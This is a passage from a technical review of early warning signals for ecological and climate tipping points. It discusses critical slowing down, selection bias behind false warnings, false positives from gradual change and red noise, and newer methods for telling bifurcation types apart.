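As Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen showed, a warning comes later when a measurement mixes the critical direction, the one that slows down, with stable ones. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found models in which the measurement contains almost nothing of the critical direction. In their main example, J is the density of juvenile prey, A that of adult prey and P that of a predator that eats only adults:

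dJ/dt = A − J/(1 + J²) − 0.05J

dA/dt = J/(1 + J²) − AP − 0.1A

dP/dt = AP − qP

Adults produce juveniles, which mature more slowly when they are crowded. As the predator's death rate, q, changes, the system reaches a fold at q = 0.553. There the predator's density drops from about 0.8 to 0.1, while the juveniles increase from about 1.1 to 8.8.

The researchers raised q from 0.4 in steps of 0.001 and averaged over 50,000 time units at each step, so a lack of data can't explain a missing signal. The predator is the species that collapses, but neither its variation nor its autocorrelation gave a warning in any set-up. The adults gave none either. The juveniles gave a warning only when random changes in the death rate affected the juveniles alone or all three groups independently. When the changes affected only the adults, or all three groups identically, no group gave a warning, and autocorrelation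 fell in all three as the collapse approached.

This happens because the predator's numbers are constant only when A = q, so predation keeps pulling the adults back to that density. Linearizing the system at the fold gives a slow direction in which a deviation of 1 in the juveniles goes with a deviation of −0.09 in the predators and none in the adults. Counts of adults or predators therefore barely show the slow change.

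The kind of shock matters because the system recovers slowly only if the shock pushes it along the slow direction. At the fold, a shock to the adults doesn't do this at all. Extra juvenile deaths reduce the number of juveniles, while extra predator deaths increase it by letting more adults live and breed. If the death rates of all the groups rise together, these two effects nearly cancel, and the push along the slow direction is about a tenth of that from a shock to the juveniles alone.

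Boerlijst and colleagues got the same result with shocks that are correlated over time, with shocks applied directly to the adult population, and at the model's other fold. In a more detailed published model, in which prey differ in body size, juvenile and adult prey again showed no warning signal. They conclude that ecologists should reject the idea of universal warning signals. One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, but three collapses in published models don't establish how common the problem is in nature. The signal is also completely absent only under a particular kind of disturbance, and separate shocks to each group would make it visible in the juveniles. But monitoring programmes often don't count juveniles. Fisheries surveys, for example, often cover only the older fish.

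### Choosing what to measure

A researcher can monitor every variable in a three-variable system, but an ocean model has far too many, so analysts usually pick one quantity in advance, such as the strength of a current. Lohmann and Gottwald (2025) argue in *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* that a quantity chosen this way cannot be expected to show a clear signal, and that some quantities will show the opposite of the expected signal. Analysts could therefore miss a transition or get a false positive.

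One proposal is to construct the quantity to monitor from the data. If the system has two valleys and weak shocks, the slowest process is the rare movement between the valleys. Once the system is close enough to the fold, the next slowest is recovery within the present valley along the direction that is flattening. Theory gives a function of the system's state that tracks this recovery, and that function should carry the strongest signal.

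The analyst estimates the function by linking every pair of data points with a weight that shrinks rapidly with the distance between them. The weights define a random walk between nearby points, and the patterns that fade most slowly in this walk approximate the functions that the theory calls for. The method assumes that the system behaves like a ball in a landscape, but Lohmann and Gottwald report strong signals in systems that violate this assumption, including a global ocean model. They typically used about 10,000 data points. They also removed a few outliers, choosing how many by trial and error to get the best performance, so the method may perform worse on a new system.

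### Cascades

Even a good measurement of the right quantity gives a forecast only if that quantity's trend continues. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line as conditions change steadily, so an analyst can extend the line to zero to estimate the threshold. This works well in the grazing model, where the recovery rates at c = 1 and c = 2 give an estimate of about 2.58 and the true value is 2.604.

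In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025), Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues examine when such a forecast fails. They list four requirements: conditions must change much more slowly than the system recovers, shocks must be weak, the estimate of stability must be reliable, and the analyst must know how far ahead the trend can be extended. A close fit over a long period does not guarantee that the analyst knows this, because the trend in conditions may turn, the system may still be too far from the fold for the straight line to hold, or another direction may be the slowest to recover for now and hide the one that will eventually lose stability.

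In a cascade, one system tips and pushes another over its own threshold. Suppose that grazing on a pasture, c, has risen from 1.5 to 1.6 over several decades. A linear extrapolation correctly shows that the threshold is centuries away at that pace. Then a neighbouring woodland, under slow pressure of its own, tips and dies back over ten years, and its animals move to the pasture until c exceeds the threshold of 2.604. The pasture's recovery rate falls before the collapse, but only during those ten years. An analyst measuring once a year would have ten points on which to base a warning, after decades of data that gave no cause for alarm.

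Ashwin and his co-authors find this pattern when a slow system drives a faster one. Warnings for the faster system typically appear only on the timescale of the slow system's collapse, not on that of the original pressure. The slow system may still show an early warning, so it is the one to monitor if the connection between them is known.

They also warn against searching for a suitable signal after the event. An analyst who chooses the quantity, smoothing and alarm threshold this way can find a signal that accurately predicts a past transition but fails on future ones. Silent catastrophes make this a dilemma, because an analyst who checks only one variable may miss the collapse, but checking many will eventually turn up a trend in one of them.

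### Sudden shocks and the partial overlap

Some abrupt changes happen without a gradual cause. In the grazing model at c = 2, the vegetated state has a biomass of 7.3 and the ridge is at 2. A fire that destroys more than 73% of the vegetation leaves the pasture on the barren side, and it stays barren even though the number of animals has not changed. The record before the fire would look like that of any other pasture at c = 2.

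Rising variance and autocorrelation, the indicators of slowing down, could still help the owner see that the pasture has become vulnerable to smaller fires. At c = 1 there is no barren state, and the pasture regrows after any fire that leaves some plants. At c = 2.5 the ridge is at 3.7, and losing 37% of the vegetation is enough to turn the pasture barren.

A shock can also change the conditions instead of the vegetation. If a new herd raises c from 2 to 3 overnight, the system passes the fold with no preceding trend. But the pasture takes about 10 time units to decline to a biomass of 2, and removing the herd within that time would save it. Ritchie and colleagues note that systems in general can survive passing a critical level if the time spent past it is short compared with how quickly they change. When conditions shift this suddenly, a quick response helps more than a better forecast.

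In a 2013 review, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings described rapid regime shifts, bifurcations and critical slowing down as three sets that overlap only partly. The best-known examples lie where all three coincide, but researchers found more and more systems outside that core as they looked further. The cases below show how the three can come apart:

| Case | Abrupt shift | Bifurcation | Slowing down |
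|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture under slowly increasing grazing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predator that eats only adult prey | Yes | Yes | Yes, but hardly visible in the predator |
| Double well with constant shocks | Yes | No | No |
| Valley that moves faster than the critical rate | Yes | Only in the moving frame | Late, and easy to miss in one record |
| Pasture after a fire, at constant grazing | Yes | No | No |
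| Population that dwindles smoothly to zero | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row describes a source of false positives, because a bifurcation with no jump can produce the same rise in variance and autocorrelation. An analyst with only a time series cannot easily tell which row applies. Telling them apart takes detailed knowledge of the system's dynamics, and Boerlijst and colleagues point out that researchers often acquire this knowledge only after the collapse.

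## Simulation: how studying only collapsed systems creates false warnings

Researchers tend to study systems that have collapsed because those are the cases that enter the historical record. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) used simulated populations to show that this selection alone can produce warning signals where no bifurcation is near.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

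The name comes from criminal trials. In People v. Collins, the prosecution had found a match for the victim's detailed description, and a mathematics instructor from a state college testified that a random person would fit it with a probability of less than 1 in 12 million. The lower courts convicted. But that figure is P(E|I), the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent. The courts needed P(I|E), the probability of innocence given the evidence. Bayes' theorem relates the two:

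P(I|E) = P(E|I) · P(I)/P(E)

Suppose that 12 million people could have committed the crime and that, on average, one innocent person fits the description as well as the culprit. If the police know only that a suspect fits it, the chance that he is innocent is about one half, not 1 in 12 million. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968, and the case became a standard example of the prosecutor's fallacy.

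A stable lake is very unlikely to go through a noise-induced transition, but a researcher who searches the records for abrupt shifts selects the few that did. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 lakes are being pushed over a fold and will all collapse, and that each of the other 9,800 has a 1.3% risk of collapsing by chance. About 130 of these will collapse, so chance accounts for 39% of the collapses that a later researcher finds.

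Boettiger suspected that records from before chance collapses differ from other records of stable systems, so that including them would do more than dilute the sample. He recalls telling Hastings, his doctoral supervisor, that historical transitions such as the climate shifts in the 2008 study by Dakos and colleagues might be chance jumps, and that selecting them might make them resemble cases with a real warning. Hastings encouraged him to demonstrate this.

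### A population that collapses by chance

Their main model follows a population of n individuals in which births and deaths occur one at a time, at random, with these average rates:

b(n) = 500n²/(n² + 200²)

d(n) = 0.5n + 180

The simulated population has few births when it is small, because individuals benefit from each other's presence. As it grows, the total birth rate levels off at 500 per unit of time. Individuals die at a rate of 0.5 each, and a cause such as harvesting kills a constant 180 more per unit of time. Births and deaths balance at a stable state of about 504 individuals and at an extinction threshold of about 250. A population above the threshold tends to return to 504, and one below it tends to die out.

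A higher death rate could push this population through a fold, but Boettiger and Hastings kept every parameter constant, so any warning signal in the runs is a false positive. With these rates, the recovery time is about 4 time units, and the population normally varies with a standard deviation of about 40. The threshold is more than six standard deviations below the stable state, and the mean wait before a chance collapse is roughly 300,000 time units.

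They simulated many copies of the population and kept the 266 that collapsed. They cut each record just before the collapse, while the population was still above the threshold, and analysed the last 500 points. They applied the standard procedure to variance and autocorrelation, with a moving window half as long as the record. For comparison, they did the same with a random sample of all the runs, collapsed or not.

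The preprint gives the number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. The larger number fits better with its statement that about 1% of simulations collapse, because 266 collapses are 1.3% of 20,000 runs but 27% of 1,000. The stated duration, 50,000 time units with a measurement every 50, is also doubtful, because about 15% of runs would collapse in that time. The code in Boettiger (2012), an online notebook entry titled *finer sampling in prosecutor's fallacy*, uses 5,000 time units with a measurement about every 0.1. About 1.5% of runs would collapse in that time, so these settings are probably closer to the ones behind the published result.

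In the collapsed runs, tau shifted towards the positive end for both indicators, and many values were well above those in runs that had the same parameters but did not collapse. The preprint shows the shift as a pair of distributions but does not give a false-positive rate for a given alarm threshold, so the direction of the bias is clearer than its size. Boettiger and Hastings found a similar shift in a second model, which moves in discrete time steps and has two stable states above zero, so the effect does not depend on extinction.

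### Why the bias arises

The bias comes from the last part of the record. In this model, a typical chance descent from the edge of the normal range to just above the threshold takes about 11 time units, or some 110 measurements at the notebook's spacing. The moving window covers 250 measurements, so the descent fills almost half of the final window and raises the variance there to about four times its normal value. Successive measurements in the descent also resemble each other more than usual, which raises the autocorrelation. Earlier windows contain only ordinary fluctuations, so both indicators tend to rise towards the end.

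Showing this effect in simulation requires frequent measurements. Boettiger's *prosecutor's fallacy initial look* describes a first attempt in which 129 of 1,000 runs collapsed and the tau values of collapsed and surviving runs looked the same. Variance rose in some collapsed runs, but also in some surviving ones. The descent had happened between measurements, so he planned to try again with finer sampling.

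Dakos and colleagues compared the eight climate records that prompted this work with artificial series from a model without any jump. A fairer comparison would use series from a stable system that end in a chance jump, because those have higher values of tau. The size of the resulting bias depends on the time between data points. If North African vegetation recovered from disturbances within a few years, a record with one point per century would not capture a chance descent, and the bias would be negligible. Boettiger and Hastings showed that such a bias can occur, but did not measure it in any real record.

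They argue that a signal before a chance collapse is a false warning even though the system did collapse. At the time of the forecast, collapse was unlikely because the system was still being pulled strongly back to its stable state. The signal looks accurate only because the researcher has discarded all the similar excursions that ended in recovery.

### Why an earlier cut does not help

In the simulation, the bias disappears if the record stops when the population last leaves its stable state, which excludes the descent. A researcher with a real record cannot do this, because locating the stable state requires knowledge of the system that they lack. The past average of the stable state is a poor guide to its present position if the system is approaching a fold, because the stable state is then moving.

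Cutting every record earlier to avoid chance descents would also discard the strongest evidence of approaching bifurcations, because indicators of slowing down rise most steeply just before a fold. Analysts usually remove only the steep fall after the threshold, as in the experiment, so the bias remains.

A forecaster also can't make this cut, because it requires hindsight. If the population has been falling for the past week, the forecaster has to decide what that decline means. A method that performs well on trimmed records therefore hasn't been tested under the conditions in which it will be used.

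### Fitting a model of the fold

Boettiger and Hastings tried a second kind of analysis on the same runs. They did not look for any rise in variance or autocorrelation but fitted an equation for a system approaching a fold:

dX = √μ (φ(μ) − X) dt + s√φ(μ) dW

Here μ is the distance from the fold, φ(μ) is the stable state at that distance, and s is the strength of the shocks. The distance changes at a rate m, which the analyst estimates from the data. The system is approaching the fold if m is negative, and conditions are constant if m is zero.

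None of the 266 estimates of m differed from zero, so the method gave no false positives in the runs where the usual indicators were biased. The equation is harder to satisfy than a test for a rising trend because it requires a shrinking μ to slow the recovery, move the stable state and change the size of the fluctuations in fixed proportion. A sudden descent after a long stable period does not fit this pattern well.

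Boettiger and Hastings warn that the result does not make the method immune to the fallacy. The test was also stricter than the customary 5% level, at which about 13 false positives would be expected in 266 stable records, because it produced none. A strict test may miss real approaches to a transition, and runs with constant conditions cannot show whether it does. *prosecutors fallacy* (Boettiger 2012), another notebook entry, mentions work by Perretti and Munch on this opposite error, in which ordinary levels of noise hide a signal that should be there.

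An earlier paper by the same two authors, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), provides some support for the method. They found that the common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions and that an indicator based on a fitted model can do better. *From patterns to predictions*, a comment in *Nature* by Boettiger and Hastings (2013), cites a similar result for North Atlantic cod, where basic knowledge of births and deaths doubled the accuracy of predictions of a simulated collapse. The weakness of such methods is that somebody has to choose the model, and a real system may have no fold.

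### The exchange with Drake

Drake, however, argued in *Early warning signals of stochastic switching* (2013) that the bias in these runs could be used to forecast purely random transitions, which researchers had thought impossible. If runs that collapse by chance tend to have rising indicators beforehand, the rise carries information about the collapse.

Boettiger and Hastings replied in the same year that this reading was too generous. In their 2012 experiment, they had selected runs that collapsed. For the reply, they selected runs that had only strayed far from the stable state. In the population model, this meant a fall to 250 individuals, the extinction threshold. Slightly more than half of the populations that reach this threshold die out, so the test still included many real collapses.

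The second test used the linear equation behind critical slowing down, which has only one stable state. The recovery rate k was 5 and the shock strength s was 3.5. The test included only runs that had reached −4, about 3.6 standard deviations from the stable state, and used the 1,500 measurements before that point. Tau again shifted towards positive values for both indicators, although no transition was possible.

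Those 1,500 measurements cover only 0.75 time units, less than four times the recovery time of 0.2, so an excursion fills much of the record. Boettiger and Hastings point out that such a short record also widens the spread of tau in the random sample. A high tau is therefore weaker evidence even of an excursion, because many runs that never strayed far also have a high tau.

The reply shows that rising indicators cannot reveal whether a second state exists. It does not settle whether they help in a system that is already known to have one. In the population model, the birth and death rates give the exact chance that a population of a given size will die out before it returns to its normal level:

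| Population size | Standard deviations below normal | Chance of dying out before recovering |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.6 | 0.03% |
| 350 | 3.8 | 0.4% |
| 300 | 5.1 | 7% |
| 250 | 6.3 | 56% |

Drake's claim is correct to the extent that the risk does rise before a chance collapse. For a population at its normal size, the chance of collapse within the next five time units is less than 0.002%, and a fall to 350 multiplies that risk by more than a hundred. Every collapse passes through 300, so an alarm at that size would catch them all, but 93% of the alarms would be false positives. An alarm at a smaller size would be more reliable but would leave less time to act, since a typical collapse goes from 350 to 275 in less than five time units.

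Births and deaths in the model depend only on the current number of individuals, so once an analyst knows that number, past variance and autocorrelation add nothing to the forecast. The analyst also needs to know where the threshold is and how strong the shocks are, which a rising tau does not reveal.

More recent work on chance transitions has moved in this direction. Shi, Serdukova and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric early warning indicator from stochastic separatrix structure*, study blooms under Arctic sea ice, where the conventional signals fail because of strong noise or short records. As the title indicates, their indicator uses the stochastic separatrix, the set of states from which a system is equally likely to end up in either of its two stable states. The indicator requires a model of the ecosystem, whereas the generic signals were meant to work without one.

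### Designs that avoid the bias

Boettiger and Hastings see replication as the only real remedy. Researchers set up many copies of a system and analyse all of them, so they cannot select only the ones that collapsed. Their 2013 comment describes one such experiment, by Drake and Griffen, on the water flea *Daphnia magna*. Some populations were short of food and others served as controls. The underfed populations varied more and more in size before they crashed, and the controls show how much variation to expect without the food shortage. In experiments with yeast, populations recovered more slowly from cuts in the nutrient supply as they neared a crash.

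The controls matter as much as the number of replicates, because the false-positive rate can't be estimated without them. A well-controlled experiment can show that a signal appears as a bifurcation approaches, but it can't show how many collapses in nature are caused by bifurcations, because the researchers themselves drive the populations towards collapse.

Answering that requires researchers to choose many natural systems before knowing their outcomes, monitor them, and report on both those that tip and those that stay stable. This is expensive when collapses are rare. At a risk of 1.3% over the monitoring period, researchers would have to follow about 770 lakes to see ten collapses. They would also need to measure every lake frequently throughout, since nobody knows in advance which ones will collapse.

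The 2013 comment suggests two substitutes for replicates when a system has none. The first is to compare the system with its own past, which requires a lot of data from well before any approach to a threshold. Undocumented changes in measurement, management or the environment can distort this comparison. The second is to simulate the system twice from real data, once with constant conditions and once with a parameter that steadily destabilises it, and check whether the proposed signal distinguishes the two simulations. This gives a false-positive rate, but only for systems that behave like the model.

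Simulation studies, such as the tests of the Koopman indicator by Nathaniel and colleagues, have since begun scoring the stable cases too. Ashwin and colleagues measure the skill of warnings over ensembles of simulated systems, using a fixed time horizon and the curve of hit rates against false-positive rates.

Ecological field research has been slower. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes still call prospective validation, which tests predictions fixed before the outcome is known, a critical challenge, and they list it with machine learning among the field's emerging frontiers. They also say that theory has not yet been fully turned into a working forecasting tool, partly because many monitoring programmes produce records that are too short or too coarse.

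## Models: warning signals when no abrupt change follows

The false positives that Boettiger and Hastings found came from selecting runs that had collapsed, in a simulated population whose recovery was not slowing. Some systems do recover more and more slowly but never collapse, as Kéfi and colleagues showed in 2013 with the grazing model described at the start.

### One pasture model with three outcomes

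Vegetation without grazing grows until it reaches its carrying capacity, K, which was 10 in the earlier examples. Kéfi and colleagues changed only this number:

dx/dt = x(1 − x/K) − c·x²/(x² + 1)

With K = 10, biomass collapses at a fold as the grazing rate c increases. With K = 5.2, biomass drops steeply near c = 1.54, but the change is continuous and reversible. This value of K is almost exactly at the model's cusp, the point where its two folds meet and disappear. With K = 2, biomass declines smoothly and there is no bifurcation.

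The researchers simulated each pasture at a series of grazing rates, with shocks of constant strength, and calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation and standard deviation from 200 points at each rate. Both indicators rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the smooth one. Every grazing rate had the same sequence of random shocks, which removed most of the scatter that a real record would have. The simulations therefore show how the indicators respond to grazing, but not how easily an analyst could detect the response.

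Recovery slows because, as the vegetation thins, the same animals eat a larger share of what is left. With K = 10, this effect eventually outweighs regrowth. With K = 2 it never does, but it still delays recovery. All three pastures have a recovery rate of 1 without grazing, so the formulas for variance and autocorrelation allow a direct comparison at c = 1:

| Carrying capacity K | Recovery rate at c = 1 | Variance at c = 1 (relative to no grazing) | Lag-1 autocorrelation at c = 1 | Variance at higher grazing rates |
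|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 1.3 | 0.46 | Rises without limit towards c = 2.604 |
| 5.2 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.57 | Becomes very large near c = 1.54 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.61 | Falls back to 1.4 at c = 2 |

At a grazing rate of c = 1, the warning signal is strongest in the pasture that will never collapse and weakest in the one that will. This order changes only at higher grazing rates.

### Transcritical and Hopf bifurcations

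Kéfi and colleagues also tested bifurcations that involve no jump. In a transcritical bifurcation, two equilibria meet and exchange stability. Their example is a pasture whose animals eat a fixed fraction of the vegetation:

dx/dt = x(1 − x/10) − cx

The vegetated equilibrium, x = 10(1 − c), is stable while c is below 1, and the bare-soil equilibrium, x = 0, is stable when c is above 1. The recovery rate of the vegetated state is 1 − c, so at c = 0.9 the variance is ten times its ungrazed value and the autocorrelation is 0.90. By then biomass has fallen in a straight line from 10 to 1, and it will recover along the same line if grazing eases while some plants survive.

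In a Hopf bifurcation, a stable equilibrium gives way to a lasting cycle. Kéfi and colleagues used a standard model of a consumer and its food, in which the food's carrying capacity slowly increases. With their parameters, the two populations settle at constant levels below a carrying capacity of 2.6. Oscillations set off by a disturbance take longer to fade as the capacity approaches 2.6, and above that value they never fade. Variance and autocorrelation peaked at both types of bifurcation.

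Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves (2023), in *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, likewise found the same qualitative trends before fold, transcritical and pitchfork bifurcations (in a pitchfork, one equilibrium splits into several). The recovery rate falls in proportion to the square root of the remaining distance before a fold, and to the distance itself before the other two. To use this difference, an analyst would need to know the distance, which is usually what they want to find out.

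### What the signals measure

Kéfi and colleagues conclude that the signals indicate a growing sensitivity to disturbance. The signals do not show what kind of change is coming or when, because the indicators rise gradually and have meaning only relative to a baseline. The state of the system can help identify the kind of change. Biomass visibly approaches zero before a transcritical bifurcation, and fading oscillations precede a Hopf bifurcation, while little seems to change before a fold. Past jumps, or a known mechanism that produces two stable states, are also evidence that a collapse is possible. Even then, the state that would follow may be uncertain. Lohmann argues in *Predicting tipping points* that a loss of local stability may have little predictive power in a climate with many alternative states.

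Kéfi and colleagues still consider the signals useful as a warning that stability may be decreasing in systems where nobody expects a collapse. They also suggest that comparing indicators across similar ecosystems might identify those at greatest risk, but they leave this for further research. One difficulty is that pastures with different carrying capacities would rank in the wrong order at c = 1, as the table above shows.

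A manager must decide whether to act on a signal when the change might be harmless. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) proposes judging a warning system by the benefits of acting on it minus the costs. If an action costs nothing, the manager should take it without waiting for a warning. In the earlier example of 10,000 lakes, the chance of tipping was 7.5% after an alarm and about 0.2% without one. If preventive action always works, the alarm should change the decision only when the action costs between 0.2% and 7.5% of the damage it would prevent.

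### Arctic sea ice

Some researchers consider Arctic sea ice a possible tipping element because open water absorbs more sunlight than ice, which speeds up melting. In *False alarms*, Wagner and Eisenman (2015) simulated an ocean-covered planet with seasons, polar ice and random weather. As the planet warmed over 300 years, the summer ice area shrank steadily to zero, with no bifurcation and no acceleration at the end. Its autocorrelation nevertheless rose markedly as the ice came close to disappearing, while its variance fell. An analyst who looked only at autocorrelation in the first 60 years would have predicted a sudden loss of the remaining ice.

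They traced the rise to heat storage. In a simplified version of the model, the temperature at the pole returns to equilibrium at a rate k = B/C, where B measures how strongly the planet sheds extra heat and C is the heat capacity of the surface. Replacing ice with open water makes C five times larger, so the recovery time rises from about one year to about five, and the autocorrelation between successive years rises from 0.37 to 0.82. But the larger heat capacity also dampens the effect of weather. The shock strength s is proportional to 1/C, so the variance s²/(2k) is also proportional to 1/C and falls to a fifth.

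Requiring both indicators to rise would avoid this false positive but not every one. In another simple model by Wagner and Eisenman, the heat a planet radiates depends on the fourth power of its temperature, so the planet sheds heat less effectively as it cools. Cooling from 0 °C to −20 °C reduces the recovery rate by about 20%, which raises both indicators, but the model has no bifurcation above absolute zero.

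In the full model, variance and autocorrelation correctly signaled a different event, rising before the planet cooled far enough for ice to abruptly cover all of it. Whether the sea-ice signal would also be false in the real Arctic depends on whether ice loss there has a bifurcation. Comprehensive climate models predict gradual loss, as Wagner and Eisenman's does. Many simpler models contain a bifurcation, which Wagner and Eisenman attribute to physical processes missing from those models. The choice of variable also mattered, because both indicators fell for ice volume.

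### Shocks that grow or last longer

The variance is s²/(2k), so doubling s² has the same effect on it as halving k. With s² = 1 and k = 1, the variance is 0.5, and it rises to 1 if s² rises to 2 or k falls to 0.5. Autocorrelation distinguishes the two cases because it stays at 0.37 when s² doubles and rises to 0.61 when k halves.

This distinction depends on shocks that are independent from one moment to the next. Real weather is persistent, as a warm week often follows another. Let Z be a persistent disturbance that fades at rate q:

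dX = (−kX + Z) dt

dZ = −qZ dt + s dW

The variance of X is then s²/(2kq(k + q)). Swapping k and q changes neither the variance nor the autocorrelation at any lag. Starting from k = q = 1 and s = 1, halving either rate increases the variance from 0.25 to 0.67 and the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.74 to 0.85. In this model, an analyst with only a record of X cannot tell whether the system is recovering more slowly or the weather has become more persistent.

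*Critical Slowing Down in Bifurcating Stochastic Partial Differential Equations with Red Noise* (2025) reports the same problem in systems that extend over space, and also reports that the two effects can cancel. In the equations above, if k halves while q doubles, the variance falls to 0.20 and the autocorrelation rises only to 0.76, so a real loss of stability would be very hard to detect.

Morr and Boers (2023), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, developed two methods that estimate the recovery rate itself and are meant to separate it from changes in the shocks. In their tests, the methods performed significantly better than existing ones. When they applied the methods to a past abrupt change in the African climate, the results indicated a real loss of stability rather than a change in the shocks. The system was already known to have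 shifted, so this test gives no information about false positives.

The strength of shocks can also depend on the state of the system. Proverbio and colleagues show that this can distort or remove the trend in variance, while autocorrelation is unaffected in their linear approximation. In the transcritical example, shocks proportional to biomass have a strength of 10s(1 − c), so the variance is 50s²(1 − c). The variance shrinks to zero as the vegetation disappears, even though recovery keeps slowing.

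### Growth curves that always give a signal

Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, looked for early warning signals in curves that cannot contain a transition. They simulated six forms of growth and six of decay (linear, quadratic, exponential, logarithmic, trigonometric and logistic), and added noise that was either constant in size or proportional to the value. Each series had 10,000 steps, and they calculated the indicators in moving windows of 500 steps. Standard deviation and autocorrelation both rose in 11 cases. The paper's text gives the total number of cases as 22, but its tables give 24.

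The false signals appeared in curves that were steeper near the end than at the start. For quadratic growth, x = (i/10,000)² at step i, the first window is almost flat and contains only noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and an autocorrelation near zero. In the last window, the curve climbs by about 0.1, which alone raises the standard deviation to about 0.03 and the autocorrelation to about 0.9. Linear growth gave no signal because the slope is the same in every window.

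Subtracting the mean of each window did not help, but removing the trend by any of three methods eliminated all the false signals. In the global temperature record, both indicators likewise rose in the raw data but not after a moving average was subtracted. This removes one reason to suspect an approaching transition but does not rule one out.

The standard procedure already includes removing trends, so these results mainly concern studies that skip that step. Jäger and Füllsack conclude that detrending is always necessary, but they ask whether it might also remove true signals. In simulations by Dakos and colleagues, too narrow a smoother reversed the rise in standard deviation before a known fold, which partly answers that question. Detrending also does not remove the warning signals from the smooth pasture or persistent weather, because in those cases the fluctuations themselves have changed.

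### Surrogate data and the choice of window

Dakos and colleagues tested their trends against surrogate data, artificial series that resemble a record but contain no approaching transition. If 30 of 1,000 surrogates, smoothed in the same way, have a tau at least as high as that of the real record, the chance of a false positive is about 3%, provided that the surrogates represent a stable system correctly.

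The simplest surrogate is the record itself in random order. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* warns against it because shuffling destroys the resemblance between neighbouring points, which makes ordinary drift in the indicator look exceptional. An autoregressive surrogate preserves this resemblance by making each value a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random shock.

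Boettiger and Hastings went further by fitting two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold. They simulated 500 series from each and compared a trend in variance with a test of which model fits better. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the two methods detected these shares of the simulated approaches to a fold:

| Record to which they fitted the models | Data points | Trend in variance | Comparison of fitted models |
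|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population under increasing stress | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a deteriorating environment | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core before the end of a glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

The trend in variance was no better than a random alarm for the water fleas and the ice core. The results for the fitted models are a best case, because the simulated systems obeyed the equations that the test assumes.

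The window length also affects the result. The error of an autocorrelation estimate is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/n), where ρ is the true autocorrelation and n is the number of points. If a record has 400 points and ρ is about 0.5, windows of 50 points give eight separate estimates, each with an error of about 0.12, while windows of 200 points give only two, each with an error of about 0.06. The larger error in short windows can hide a small rise, and long windows leave too few independent values to establish a trend. In *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011), Kuehn found a clear rise in autocorrelation when he averaged 10,000 simulated runs, but a single run fluctuated so much that the rise was hard to interpret.

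Many analysts therefore try a range of settings. *Regime shifts driven by dynamic correlations in gene expression noise* (2016) used windows from 25% to 71% of the series and smoothing widths from 5% to 100%. Reporting results for the whole range shows whether a trend depends on one setting, but picking the best result makes false positives more likely. With 20 independent settings and a 5% test, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Real settings overlap, so the true figure is lower. Analysts can estimate it by running the same search on every surrogate and comparing the best results.

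Even a correct test rejects only the model that generated the surrogates. Given enough data, the smooth pasture with K = 2 would give a significant result against stable autoregressive series, because its recovery does slow down as grazing increases. Chance is then an unlikely explanation for the signal, but the signal could still come from a harmless change.

### Signals specific to abrupt change

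*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) introduces a method called TIPMOC. The researchers tested it on a linear system whose variance grows in a straight line without a bifurcation, and on the pasture model with K = 2, and concluded that it can avoid false positives. But a method based only on variance cannot distinguish an approaching fold from growing shocks that happen to raise the variance along the same curve. In the researchers' simulations, correlated noise barely reduced the chance of detecting a bifurcation but made the estimate of its position much less accurate.

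Other researchers look for the type of bifurcation in the fluctuations themselves. Sanders and Bastiaansen (2025), in *Early warning of critical transitions*, aimed to distinguish tipping points from Turing destabilizations, in which a uniform state breaks up into a spatial pattern, such as patches of vegetation. Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026) published a follow-up under the same main title, which asks whether an approaching bifurcation is supercritical or subcritical. After a supercritical bifurcation, the new state grows smoothly out of the old one. At a subcritical one, the system can jump to a distant state. The simplest equation with both types is

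dx/dt = −kx + bx³

If b is negative, the pull back to equilibrium gets stronger with distance, and the system moves away gradually when k passes zero. If b is positive, the pull weakens with distance, and the unstable equilibria at x = ±√(k/b) move toward the stable one as k falls. Variance and autocorrelation depend mainly on k, so they rise in both cases as k falls. Sanders and colleagues estimate b by fitting the observed rate of change as a function of x and x³, and use its value to classify the bifurcation.

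They simulated 100 records of each type, rescaled so that the shocks and b both had a size of 1, and varied k from 100 down to 0.1. With records of 5,000 time units, the AUC for telling the two types apart was above 0.6 at k = 100 and almost 1 at k = 10. Classification was also almost perfect with records of 100 to 500 units, but only close to the point where chance jumps became frequent. With records shorter than 10 units, the AUC stayed below about 0.7 over most of the range of k, and it fell to 0.42 with the shortest records.

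These records are very long. At k = 10, a disturbance fades in 0.1 time units, so 5,000 units cover 50,000 recovery times. For a lake that recovers in a month, that is more than 4,000 years of constant conditions. With k near 3, where chance jumps are common, 100 units cover about 300 recovery times, or 25 years for the same lake. Stronger shocks reduce the length of record needed because they push the system far enough from equilibrium for the x³ term to matter, but they also make an early jump more likely.

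Measuring at many locations also shortens the record needed. Sanders and colleagues used the whole spatial field in the Swift–Hohenberg equation, a standard model of pattern formation, and reached high accuracy with records of 20 units or less. However, chance jumps seemed more likely in this model, possibly because a jump could start anywhere in the field.

All of these tests used simulated data from equations whose form the researchers knew, with an equilibrium fixed at zero. The method also assumes that the leading nonlinear term is cubic, whereas in a fold, such as the collapse of the grazed pasture, it is quadratic. Sanders and colleagues list other types of bifurcation and real observations as next steps.

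## Field monitoring: ecosystems that did and did not collapse

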